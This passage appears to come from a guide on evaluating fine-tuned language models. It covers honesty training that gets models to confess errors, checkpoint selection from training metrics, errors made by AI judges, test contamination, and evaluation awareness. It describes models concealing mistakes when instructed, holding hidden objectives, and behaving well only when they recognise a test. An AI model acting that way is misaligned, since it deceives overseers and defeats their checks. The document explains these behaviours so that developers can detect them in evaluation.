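Two valid tests can rank models in opposite orders if they measure different things. This happened in an experiment with self-report fine-tuning, a supervised method that doesn't use preference pairs. Each training example is a short conversation in which the model answers a factual question and then says truthfully whether its answer was right. Half of the answers are correct. Training a model to admit small errors this way is meant to make it admit to more serious deception too.

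Chaurasia, Tan and Li trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the same questions, changing only the source of the wrong answers. The off-policy version was trained with wrong answers that GPT-4.1 never gave, and the on-policy version with GPT-4.1's own mistakes.

In one honesty test, the researchers attributed a right or wrong answer to the model, told it to argue for that answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer had been truthful. The score is the confession rate after wrong answers minus the rate after right ones. The off-policy version scored 48 points and the on-policy version 5, no better than the untrained model. The off-policy version was also much better at admitting to a hidden objective in a different setting, as a tutor.

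The ranking reversed on factual questions that GPT-4.1 had originally answered correctly. The off-policy version got 48% of them wrong, compared with 11% for the on-policy version. The post gives the untrained model's error rate as both "essentially 0%" and 9%, so on-policy training added between 2 and 11 points.

Averaging the two test scores would hide the disagreement between them. If accuracy is 100 minus the percentage error rate, the off-policy version scores 48 on honesty and 52 on accuracy, an average of 50, and the on-policy version scores 5 and 89, an average of 47. The averages are nearly equal, although the off-policy version answers about half the questions wrongly and the on-policy version conceals its mistakes when told to. If each test had its own minimum score, a developer of a general assistant would probably reject both versions.

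When the scores disagree, the model's purpose can determine whether to accept it. An auditor checking a model for hidden objectives could fine-tune a copy and question that copy, which doesn't need to be good at trivia. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the off-policy method is suitable only for this kind of audit. Their results come from one model and mostly one random seed, so the trade-off may be different elsewhere.

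The experiment also shows that the choice of test prompt can affect which version a developer accepts. When the researchers gave no instruction to defend the answer, both trained versions and the untrained model confessed reliably. When told to defend it, the untrained model failed to confess, but both trained versions still did. The two versions differed only when told to conceal mistakes. A developer who had stopped testing at the instruction to defend the answer would have found them equally honest and chosen the on-policy version for its accuracy.

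### What training metrics can still do

Training metrics are useful for finding bugs because they take little compute and are available at every step, but they can't be used to decide whether to accept a model. Before the first update, every implicit reward is zero, so DPO's loss should start at 0.693, and KTO's at 0.5 if both class weights are 1. A clearly different value suggests a mistake such as loading the wrong reference model. A margin that stays near zero, as in Manacá-1B's short run, means training has barely changed the model's preferences.

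Swapped labels are harder to catch. If a developer accidentally marks the worse responses as chosen, the model can learn that preference just as easily, and the margin rises normally. Reward accuracy on a few dozen correctly labelled pairs would reveal the mistake, because it would fall during training.

The metrics can also show when to stop a broken run, for instance if the loss becomes undefined or the chosen reward suddenly collapses. A gradual fall in the chosen reward alone is too ambiguous to justify stopping a run.

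Training metrics can help reduce a long list of checkpoints to a few worth testing. A developer could leave out checkpoints that have hardly moved from the reference model and those from after a collapse, and test a few spread across the rest of the run. Testing fewer candidates also reduces selection bias. With four equally good checkpoints instead of 16, the expected inflation in the earlier example falls from 7 points to about 4. Ranking the checkpoints by margin and testing only the top few would be risky, because in Tang's run with the largest margin, the model had lost some of its skills.

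Chang and colleagues' experiments support using metrics only for this coarse filtering. On mathematics, checkpoints chosen by the accuracy of their generated answers were 0.7 points better than checkpoints chosen by teacher-forced loss on the same number of examples. Choosing by loss was worse than keeping the last checkpoint, and choosing by generated answers was not detectably better than keeping it, even with about 300 validation examples.

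These were supervised runs, but the last checkpoint of a DPO run may be badly over-optimised. It is still worth including in the comparison, along with the model from before preference training. The developer has no reason to prefer a checkpoint that can't beat both on new questions.

### When to distrust a pass

A scorer's mistakes can make a model look better than it is, even on a large sealed test. simpledirect's judge, GPT-4o, checked claims against web search results, but 22 of its 43 verdicts on the released model relied on its own reasoning without a retrieved source. The developers also didn't record which version of GPT-4o they used, so nobody can repeat the scoring exactly. A second AI model later confirmed all 15 answers GPT-4o had marked as fabrications, but it had seen the original verdicts and did not check the answers GPT-4o had passed.

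In an acceptance test, missed fabrications matter more than false alarms because they let a bad model through. The developers had GPT-4o rescore 20 answers it had passed, without showing it its earlier verdicts, and it found no fabrications. That result is still compatible with up to 16% of passed answers being fabrications. If 16% of the 85 passed answers on the development prompts were fabrications, there would be about 14 more than were counted, and the released model's fabrication rate would be 24% instead of 8.6%. This is only a rough upper limit, because the sample wasn't a simple random one and a judge that rechecks its own verdicts may repeat its mistakes.

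To find such errors, people should label a random sample of both passed and failed answers from each model under comparison. A judge's error rate can differ between models, as happened with simpledirect's phrase search when the models learned to hedge. Missing scores should also be counted, because the judge may have refused to rate some answers, as Manacá-1B's judge did. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* adds that variation between repeated runs and uncertainty in the judge's verdicts can make comparisons unreliable, so a model that passes narrowly should have to pass a second run.

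A model can also pass because it has seen the test. simpledirect searched for five-word sequences shared between its held-out prompts and 80,752 prompts from its training data, and found none. It first planted two known matches, one exact and one slightly altered, to confirm that the search worked. Such searches can find copied text but not a paraphrase or a question about the same obscure fact. simpledirect also can't search the data Mistral used to train the original model, because it doesn't have that data. Writing new prompts after training is a better safeguard. If a model does much better on old prompts than on new ones, the developer should test an untrained model on both sets before suspecting contamination, because the new set may be harder.

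Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, can cause a false pass that neither new prompts nor a better judge will prevent. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real conversations but recognises 80% of test prompts and always behaves well on those. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 2%. With 400 prompts, the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 4%, and a larger test would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

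A developer can check whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test by running the same prompts twice, once with a note that the conversation is a test and once with details that make it look real. If the model behaves better with the note, its normal test score probably overstates how well it behaves in real use. If it behaves the same, the result is less informative, since the model may recognise both versions as tests. Prompts from real conversations, used with users' permission and with the tools available in deployment, give fewer clues that the model is being tested. After release, the developer can also compare the failure rate in a sample of real use with the rate predicted by the acceptance evaluation.

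Evaluation awareness is a practical concern for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, but for a small model trained on a thousand preference pairs, a faulty scorer or too few questions is probably more likely to cause a false pass.
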